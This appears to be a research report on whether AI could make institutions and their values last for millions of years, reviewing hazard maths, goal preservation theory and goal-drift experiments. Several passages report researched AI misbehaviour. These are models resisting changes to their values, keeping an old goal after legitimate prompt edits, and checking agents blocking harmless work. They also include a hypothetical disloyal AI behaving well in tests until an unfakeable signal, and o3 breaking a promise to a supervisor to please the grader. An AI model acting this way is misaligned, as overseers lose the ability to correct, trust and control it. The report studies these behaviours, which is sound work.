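Computer viruses would be unlikely to evolve by accident in an AI-run institution, unlike the biological viruses that cause pandemics. Biological viruses evolve because organisms make occasional mistakes when copying their genes, and error correction would remove nearly all such mistakes from software. Someone could still write a computer virus deliberately. The institution would have to prevent this by controlling its opponents, which is a political problem.

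The Sun sets a later limit. As it brightens, complex life on Earth will probably die out within one to two billion years, and the Sun is likely to swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. An institution could survive by moving to a few nearby star systems, close enough for messages to arrive within a few years. It could also spread across galaxies too far apart to communicate, if each expedition carried the same values and procedure for settling differences with any others it met. But reaching the stars requires new technology, so an institution that protected its values by banning technological change might last for millions of years and then end when Earth became uninhabitable.

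Alien civilisations are the hardest limit to estimate, since they might be stronger than anything from Earth at first contact. Hanson expects competition from expanding aliens "in roughly a billion years", and says that talk of values lasting forever is therefore irrelevant. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a model in which first contact is probably billions of years away even on assumptions that favour aliens. The outcome of contact would depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. If nobody could take territory from an established civilisation, each could keep its own values. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach, and an institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never face outsiders again.

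Hanson's limit rules out permanence, but a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. Even an effect that lasted a million years would last far longer than any predicted by sceptics who expect effects to wash out.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a stable society could last millions of years on Earth, because it would not need economic growth or technological progress to do so. Lasting billions or trillions of years raises the further problems of space travel, aliens and unknown physics, which may matter because people have studied the 13-billion-year-old universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely cause of failure. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support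 at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. They reached the 20% by judgement rather than calculation, and it does not include the chance that anyone will build such a society.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A constant hazard rate may be the wrong assumption for a regime that uses each period of security to arrange a longer one. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the example of ten secure years leading to twenty and then forty, and calls the result "lock-in escape velocity". The regime's control can also expand, perhaps from staying in office to fixing particular laws. Finnveden and colleagues had already pointed out that this gradual approach is easier to begin, because the founders need not commit all the resources at once, have all the technology at the start or know exactly what they want to make permanent.

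MacAskill doesn't say how risky each step would be, but the report's own calculations show how much this matters. Suppose a regime has held power for ten years and has a 10% risk of falling each time it tries to double its tenure. Its chance of completing ten doublings, and so lasting about 10,000 years, would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. As the doublings continue, the chance tends to zero.

Now suppose the risk starts at 10% but halves each time. The chance of survival is then

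$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \cdots \approx 0.81$$

and it settles near 81% however long the process continues. This regime really does reach escape velocity. It isn't enough for the risks to keep shrinking, because they must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If they went 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the step), their sum would grow without limit and the regime would eventually fall.

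Halving the risk at every step is difficult because each step lasts twice as long as the one before, so the yearly hazard rate has to fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time. The rate would be about 1% during the first step of ten years, 0.26% during the next twenty years, and 0.06% during the forty after that. A regime might manage this for a while by disarming its rivals and replacing human officials with AI systems, but it would also need to reduce every danger that doesn't come from people. If the risk from natural disasters stayed at 1 in 10 million a year, a step lasting 1.3 million years would carry a risk of about 12%, even if the regime were secure against revolt.

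Even a regime that never reaches escape velocity could last a very long time. If its risk of ending were 10% each time its age doubled, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting 1.3 million years and a 6% chance of lasting 1.3 billion. With a constant risk of 1% a year, its chance of lasting even 10,000 years would be practically zero. MacAskill's argument therefore doesn't require escape velocity, but it does require the yearly risk to keep roughly halving each time the regime's age doubles. He gives reasons why a regime would want to reduce its risk this way, and the technology he describes might make it possible. No past regime has lasted long enough to show that the pattern can continue for hundreds of thousands of years.

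### What AI would have to change in Tarsney's model

Helping to found an institution can stop making a difference because the institution ends, or because other people would by then have founded the same one anyway. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models both possibilities in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*.

In the model, an action is meant to put the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in. Later events, which Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events", can cancel the difference. A negative event takes the world out of the better state, while a positive event would have put the world into that state even if the action had failed. If these events arrive at a combined rate of r per year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). The model counts t from a thousand years in the future, so the action must first make a difference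 that lasts until then.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme that gives people an extra 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. The other reduces the risk of human extinction. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked on nothing but reducing this risk for a thousand years, it would raise the chance of surviving that period by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

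If humanity stays on Earth and its population and welfare stay about the same, civilisation produces about 600,000 of these units a year. Multiplying by the change in probability gives an expected gain of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units a year for as long as the effect lasts. The effect lasts 1/r years on average, so the total expected gain is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/r units. The extinction project therefore beats the health programme only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year.

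If people settle other star systems, the future's value per year grows with the volume of space they have reached, which increases roughly with the cube of time. If settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and an average star has 300 million people around it, the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000. A longer-lasting effect is also worth far more in this version, because it lasts into the period when civilisation is largest. The table gives the expected value of the extinction project for different values of r, with the health programme worth 1.

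| Cancelling events per year (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.12 | 1.45 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System one day supported a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold for a civilisation that never left the Solar System would rise to about 0.6% a year. The project also does not need to affect the very distant future. If people settle the stars and r is 1 in 100,000, 99% of the project's value arrives within about a million years, so Hanson's aliens would hardly matter.

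Tarsney thinks r is probably higher for reforms to institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. For r to be low, AI would have to make both harder. An AI-run institution that resisted all opposition would only prevent people from undoing the reform. Suppose such an institution had a 1 in a million chance of ending each year, but without it there would be a 1% chance each year of someone else founding the same thing. Then r would be about 1%, and the founders' effect would last about a century on average. r can be very low only if the situation without the institution would also be durable, as in Greaves and MacAskill's case of a choice between persistent states.

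A reform to institutions also has less at stake than survival. Suppose it would improve the value of the future by 5%, with the same tiny chance of success that Tarsney gives the extinction project. If humanity settled the stars, the reform would have a higher expected value than the health programme only if r were below about 6 in 100,000 a year, roughly 160 times lower than 1%. If humanity stayed on Earth, the reform would have a lower expected value than the health programme even if nothing ever cancelled it, because the model allows only 500 million more years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. These comparisons use Tarsney's pessimistic assumptions about how little $1 million can do, and a more effective reform could have a higher expected value than the health programme at a much higher r.

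Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly to make the test hard for longtermism. He questions the common expectation that the danger will fall as civilisation matures, arguing that most of today's worst risks were unimaginable a century ago and that more technology may bring new ones. Uncertainty about r works much like a falling r, because the longer an effect lasts, the more likely it is that the true rate was low all along. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% a year and a 10% chance that AI has cut it to 1 in 10 million. The chance that an effect lasts a million years is then about 9%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Using the average of the two rates would wrongly put the chance at practically zero. For the same reason, Schwitzgebel's argument from compounding odds works only if the low rates can be almost completely ruled out.

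Someone who wants to influence the distant future therefore doesn't need to be confident that AI will make institutions last. In Tarsney's calculations, the extinction project is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is then 1 in a million or lower. Tarsney is uneasy about decisions that depend on such small probabilities of enormous gains. A 10% chance of a very low r would largely remove that worry where persistence is concerned, but the storage calculations can't justify that figure because they leave out the risk that a learning AI will gradually change its goals.

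## Theoretical arguments on whether a learning AI keeps its goals

Error correction could keep a stored mind unchanged for millions of years, but a mind has to run to govern anything, and it learns while it runs. If it comes to care about something new because of an argument, its goals have changed without any hardware error.

Some changes to an AI system's goals are harmless. For example, a system charged with preventing epidemics should abandon its plan to stockpile one vaccine when it learns that another works better. Stockpiling the first vaccine was a subgoal, which the system pursued only because it served the final goal of preventing epidemics. It is harder to determine whether learning also changes final goals.

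### Why an agent would guard its goals

Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their goals unless their designers counteracted the tendency. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a random fault or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would act against its original goal. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro therefore expected AI systems to study themselves closely before altering their own code, and to make their goals explicit so that later versions would serve the same ones.

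Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals. He considers it more basic than survival, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy if a later agent will pursue the same goals.

Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others inspect its code, so that they would trust it to keep a deal. It might acquire a taste for revenge, even at its own expense, to deter attackers, a case Omohundro credits to Shulman. It might delete part of its goals to save storage. It might also change its goals because it has a goal about them, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. A dominant institution would have less need than a competing AI to change its goals for bargaining or deterrence, because it would have no serious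 rivals.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems about agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the rule by which they score outcomes. In one example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its scoring rule with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose the AI now averages 0.6 per game and gives each game 90% of the weight of the one before, so the weights add up to 10. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

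| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping the rule | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever rule it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its present rule, assuming that it will keep playing as before | 6 | 6 |
| By its present rule, foreseeing that it would stop trying to win | 6 | 0 |

An agent like the one in the top row replaces its goal. An agent like the one in the middle row is indifferent to replacing its goal and might do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current goals, as in the bottom row.

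The theorems cover changes that an agent chooses to make to itself. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because even as a learner's behaviour changes, the rule that turns its whole history into actions stays fixed. The theorems also assume that agents plan perfectly. They therefore support Omohundro's claim about motives, but they don't show that a real system could learn for centuries and keep its goals.

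Even the claim about motives has critics. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, but by then she no longer wants it blue. The critic thought Marian's mistake came on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and refused a necessary step towards it. Replying to other critics, one of the paper's authors said it claimed only that instrumental rationality alone would not require an AI to keep its goals, though the AI might well keep them.

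This disagreement matters little to founders who want a stable institution, since they could try to build an AI that judges the future by its present goals. It matters more for predicting whether an AI would keep its goals if nobody had designed it to.

To keep its goals, an agent needs the ability as well as the motive. It must know what its goals are, foresee which experiences would change them, and be able to avoid those experiences or undo their effects. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what they are. A new police officer may sincerely intend never to become cynical but still be cynical after twenty years in the job.

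### Goals tangled up with knowledge

Some designs would make it much easier for a learning AI to keep its goals. If an AI stored its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction would be nearly enough to preserve them. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as a possibility but doesn't rely on it, because humans, the only general intelligence we know of, seem to work differently. Human values appear to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and experience alters all of these.

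Human values also change with hunger, age and social pressure. These influences were probably useful to our ancestors. Finnveden and colleagues argue that designers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such influences on the AI. But designers could not remove learning from a system that has to deal with new situations.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that values cannot be separated from intelligence because they determine what an agent notices. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No agent could check all of them against a single goal, and the real world offers far more options than chess. Heylighen concludes that a realistic utility function is physically impossible to compute, and that intelligent agents must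 rely on many implicit and partly conflicting values to pick out what is relevant.

Chess programs are a counterexample to the stronger part of this conclusion. Their only goal is to win, and they beat every human player by using rough estimates of which positions are promising. A single final goal can therefore guide an agent that examines only a tiny fraction of its options. But the agent's moves then depend mostly on its estimates, so it can go wrong if they get worse, even if its goal stays fixed. In chess, bad estimates show up as lost games, whereas an AI with the goal of preserving democracy would get no such clear signal that it had started to misjudge what democracy requires.

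### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

A goal can also lose its meaning while the file that contains it stays the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not refer to atoms at all, so the agent can't tell which states of the world satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

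De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals from an old model to a new one and tried it on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The program searched for the translation that best allowed each model to simulate the other. It translated a position from one model into the other, predicted the result of a move there, translated that result back, and measured how far the result was from the correct prediction. It did the same for what the agent would see.

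In the best result from ten runs, the program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one. It matched the new second place with the old second, matched the new fourth with the old third, and divided the new middle place about equally between those two old places. After translation, the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

The example works partly because the agent can see the end of the corridor. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the third of the original four places. The same translation would give the new fourth place a score of 1 and the new third place about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That would be correct if the goal was to stand next to the right-hand end, but not if it was to stand in the third place from the left. Both descriptions fit the same place in the old model, so the original goal gives no reason to prefer either.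 De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged that it would need too much computation for large models.

A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), gives conditions under which such a translation is certain to succeed. In the simplest case, two models can translate a concept if either of two sets of observations is enough to determine it, and the two sets give no further information about each other once it is known. Temperature roughly meets these conditions. Either of two large samples of gas from the same sealed container is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, one sample gives almost no further information about the other. Physicists did keep the concept of temperature when they adopted quantum mechanics.

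Exact matches of this kind don't always exist, and most of the interesting matches are approximate. Democracy is a less promising concept than temperature because we recognise it by several signs that could stop occurring together. Regular elections, a free press and citizens' real influence over the law have often gone together, but a new technology might preserve the elections while removing the influence.

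### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself or designs its replacement also has to judge whether the new version will keep its goals. *Tiling agents*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed the problem of trust between successive versions in a 2013 paper also called "Tiling Agents".

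Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same policy. It can't foresee every situation the successor will meet, so it can't check each action in advance. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent must prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent might be able to prove that a weaker set of axioms is reliable, but then each generation would be a worse reasoner than the last.

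This "Löbian obstacle" prevents an agent from being completely certain of its successors' goals in this way, but it doesn't imply that those goals will be different. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own reliability, as a partial way around the obstacle. A high probability may still be too low for a very long-lived institution, because a tiny risk at each replacement compounds over many of them.

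In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove the related result that no automated check guaranteed to finish can approve every real improvement and reject everything else. They construct a candidate program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. The same limit applies to checks that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

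The theorem shows only that no check can be perfectly safe without blocking some real improvements. A sufficiently cautious institution could accept that limit, because a check that rejects every update never approves a bad one. Moser and colleagues' result about limited tests is more troubling for an institution that does upgrade its AI. A check that runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time can reliably find those that improve the tested score. But they also construct a series of updates that each raise the tested score and lower the true one. Comparing each version with the original, rather than with the one just before it, would catch small visible changes that add up, but not the changes in this series.

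Whether real systems would follow such a path is unknown. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the existing proofs of goal preservation as conditional results for idealised agents, and says it is an open question whether they apply to long series of real updates. It also warns that an AI able to revise its own method of improvement could weaken the safeguards in that method.

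### Why immortal things still change

Hanson doubts that an AI's values could be separated from the rest of its mind. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he adds that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. A reader of his post suggested that firms decay because founders leave, valuable know-how gets lost, and arrogance, bureaucracy and complacency set in.

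An institution that could reset its members would avoid some of these causes of drift. A firm can't bring back its founders as they were at the start, so each generation of staff learns the firm's purpose from the one before. An AI-run institution could restart its original judge at any time and staff its offices with copies that had never grown complacent. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that some of the drift in current AI systems comes from accumulated context rather than retraining, so a reset would remove that drift too.

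But resetting a mind doesn't undo changes in the world around it. A founder brought back after a century would find new products, laws and customers, and would depend on the current managers to explain them. Those managers would also decide when to bring the founder back and whether to obey. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against the parts of an institution that brief the stored minds and carry out their rulings. If these parts can change freely, the stored minds may have little real power, even if they are perfectly preserved.

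### What an institution could do about drift

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to keep an institution's goals stable even if the individual AI systems in it sometimes change theirs. To see how these would work together, suppose the constitution says that citizens shall make the laws by voting, and the founders have stored an AI judge that spent years learning what they meant. Three centuries later, engineers invent a "proxy", a program that predicts a citizen's votes with 99% accuracy and can vote on every bill for them. The institution has to decide whether the constitution allows proxies to vote.

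It first starts the judge from its saved state. The judge has experienced none of the past three centuries, so they can't have changed its values. It also knows nothing about proxies and needs a briefing, which could affect its decision. It may approve if it first hears that a proxy is like a secretary filling in a ballot, but may not if it first hears that hardly anyone has read a bill for twenty years.

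The institution can therefore start many copies of the judge and give them different summaries, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies can also advise on how to brief the others. If twelve copies all reach the same verdict, the order probably didn't matter. If the six that first heard the case for proxies approve and the other six refuse, the verdict depends on the order, which the judges themselves would consider irrelevant.

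A majority vote among the copies removes effectively random errors of judgement, much as it removes errors in stored bits. The copies would have to vote before discussing the case, because discussion could spread one copy's mistake to the rest. Voting would not help if the stored judge had misunderstood the founders from the beginning.

Other AI systems then apply the ruling. They don't need to understand everything the founders valued, as long as they intend to follow the judges' interpretation and ask when they are unsure. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour this arrangement for complex goals, partly because supervisors can compare an official's prediction of a ruling with the actual ruling. As in Shulman's scheme, the institution could reset officials frequently if their work required little memory. If engineers had to study proxies for years, copies with much less exposure to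 the subject could supervise them and approve each new design.

Supervisors could also test officials in simulated crises, but a disloyal official might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that no tester could fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise officials whenever such an unprecedented input arrived, or try to read their intentions from their internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a willing institution could eventually develop AGI transparent enough for this, but they are quite uncertain.

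If the judges still can't agree about proxies, the institution can choose an answer that is safe but perhaps not the best, such as a ban. It could also build simple AI systems to recognise the argument that divided the judges and keep it away from everyone else. A more fearful institution might stop all philosophical inquiry that could change its values. In the extreme case, it would halt technological progress too, so nobody would invent proxies. This would remove most of the need for learning but cause stagnation.

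Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of change. They add that repeatedly resetting and testing minds might do serious harm if AI systems have moral status. That would give ethical founders a reason to avoid some of these methods but would not stop unscrupulous ones.

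### Telling drift from learning

Suppose a copy of the judge studies proxies for ten years and decides to allow them, while a fresh copy would refuse. The experienced copy may have lost its respect for self-government, or it may have learned that proxies give citizens more control over the law. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a judge's values have drifted:

- Its conclusion plainly contradicts a clear statement of the original values.
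- A less-informed copy, given a short and accurate summary of the conclusion or the reasoning, is confident that the judge has broken a rule that it never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on the order of the arguments, or on some other feature of the process that the judge itself considers irrelevant.

If a less-informed copy of an AI checks what the AI has learned, the copy may reject real learning. A doctor from 1800 would be horrified by an accurate report that a surgeon had deliberately stopped a patient's heart, and would need to learn about heart-lung machines to see that the surgeon was trying to save the patient. Enough explanation might similarly persuade the copy, but it would then have gone through some of the learning it was supposed to check.

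People who test today's AI systems have a similar problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for distinguishing an AI that changes its priorities because of new military intelligence from one that has misinterpreted its commander's intent.

Some changes can't be classed as drift or learning until the founders say what they wanted to preserve. If founders wrote that all citizens were equal but allowed only men to vote, an AI judge that later extended the vote to women would depart from their verdict while following their stated principle. This would be drift if they had wanted the institution to keep their opinions, but learning if they had wanted it to apply their principles better than they had. An institution could also allow change only through a few approved channels, such as elections or moral debate. It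 would then preserve a procedure for choosing values rather than a particular set of values.

### If reflection leads everyone to the same place

If an institution allows its values to change through moral debate, its founders' values could become irrelevant. Finnveden and colleagues accept that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving in much the same way. This could happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover, or if agents with different values find reasons to compromise, even with distant civilisations they will never meet.

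The claim that AI could stabilise many different sets of values would then be false for these institutions, but it would still be true for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. Founders who allowed open-ended reflection would have little influence over where it led, but their decision to allow it could make an enormous difference.

High intelligence alone would not guarantee this convergence. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Even if a fully rational agent would recognise moral facts and act on them, a very capable planner might lack the faculty this requires. Heylighen disagrees in the case of today's language models, because they absorb human values from the human writing they learn from. If he is right, AI systems might agree with one another because they learned from the same texts, so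 their agreement would not be good evidence that they had discovered moral truths.

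## Experiments on whether current AI systems hold their goals

Researchers can test some of these ideas on today's language models, which increasingly work through long tasks without supervision. They test whether a model keeps pursuing an assigned goal through a long task, whether its values survive further training, and whether those values are the ones its designers intended. A model can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. For example, a model that cared only about pleasing its examiners might finish every task without distraction and keep the same values through any amount of retraining, which would make those unintended values harder to correct.

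### Keeping an assigned goal through a long task

"Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. Each agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) set a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent could buy from two groups of stocks, one that served its goal and one that worked against it. At each step, which represented three months of trading, it also received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal but didn't order a change.

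The drift score compares the share of available money that went into the right stocks with the share in an undisturbed run. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. The worst possible score was 1. After 30 steps, agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift. The emails that caused the most drift appealed to values that developers train into models, such as helpfulness. For example, an email about helping pension funds did more to turn agents away from cutting emissions than a blunt demand did.

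In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, by which time the agent's record of its own work exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, always put at least as large a share of its money into the right stocks as it had in undisturbed runs. Its only lapse came in the hardest conditions, when it failed to sell a small part of what it had bought during the profit phase.

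The length of the record didn't explain much of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a filler message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the profit phase but replaced the agents' replies with random strings, the agents did worse the more of these replies they had seen. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

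In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, most of them from 2025. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

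In a longer version of the handover, many models invested new money correctly but left their predecessor's purchases in place, despite explicit instructions to use the total budget. Unclear instructions did explain some of the drift in the ordinary handover test, where GPT-5-mini struggled until the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings. It then followed the goal consistently.

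*AGI and Lock-in* proposes restarting a stored AI judge and briefing it on each case. The handover experiments suggest that if the briefing included a record of earlier decisions, another decision-maker's drift could be enough to make the judge drift too.

An agent can also keep behaving the same way while pursuing the wrong goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let an agent maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The experimenters counted this as a failure because the new prompt was the agent's legitimate instruction. If an intruder had edited the prompt, the same behaviour would have looked like loyalty. A lasting institution would need AI systems that could tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones, which a model that simply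 continues what it was doing can't do.

A model's general obedience to its system prompt was also not a good guide to how well it would hold its goal. When a user's message openly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, although its reasoning version had held its goal better than Qwen3-235B after a handover.

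Failures that look like drift can have different causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal is no longer in the text the agent is reading, from "binding drift", in which the goal is still there but the agent applies it to the wrong thing. An agent told by a bank to freeze one customer's account would freeze nothing under commitment drift and the wrong account under binding drift. Reminding it to freeze an account would not help with binding drift.

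When several agents divide up a task, each can also put its own role ahead of the shared goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a checking agent that rejects work that already meets the goal. An institution that used AI supervisors to prevent drift could have this problem throughout its bureaucracy. Its inspectors might block harmless decisions because their job was to find faults, and the institution would gradually stop doing what its founders wanted even though every AI system still followed its instructions.

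### Values after further training

All the goals in the trading experiments came from prompts. Models also acquire dispositions through training, and these can change with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this could make a model broadly misaligned in its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society. Researchers call the effect "emergent misalignment". Unlike a jailbroken model, which has been tricked into complying with harmful requests, the fine-tuned model may still refuse such requests while its answers to other questions get worse.

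In later experiments, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports also produced the effect, and it appeared in three families of models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). A rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it, and that is about the simplest addition anyone can make to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Error correction would not catch such a change, because the new weights are the ones the engineers meant to store.

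Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task misaligned its answers to some questions more than others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which answers would become misaligned. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

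Researchers have also found possible defences. Fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity, so inspectors could look for them by comparing the model before and after training. Developers can also penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, and researchers have used such a penalty to look for ways to teach a model a narrow task without causing the broad shift. Both methods would suit an institution whose AI has to learn something new, because it would have the original model for comparison. But penalising every departure would also discourage changes that the founders would have welcomed.

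Narrow training can improve a model's values broadly as well as worsen them, and it can make good values more robust. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, could broadly improve a model's behaviour if the rewards favoured traits such as truthfulness. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after 100 training steps. Its behaviour improved in areas outside the training examples and held up better against prompts meant to give it a bad persona. Their results on other models were much weaker, and they suspect this was because their training data was not good enough and newer models had less room to improve.

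Arike and colleagues note that some models have tried to prevent changes to their values without any prompt telling them to. Founders who wanted their AI to keep its values might welcome this tendency, but only if those values were the ones they had intended.

### Whether the values are the intended ones

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its designers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

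Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows the grader or the users when their preferences conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI systems behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how often each used a given style. If each copy used the style it had been taught the grader rewards more often than the other copy did, the model was following the grader over the users.

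The experimenters used documents rather than prompts because a capable model might recognise a prompt about graders as a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the three other kinds of task, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The experimenters attribute this error mostly to weak training of that version.

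They then tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the model sided more with the grader at later stages. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, had much less effect. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

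| Stage of training | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

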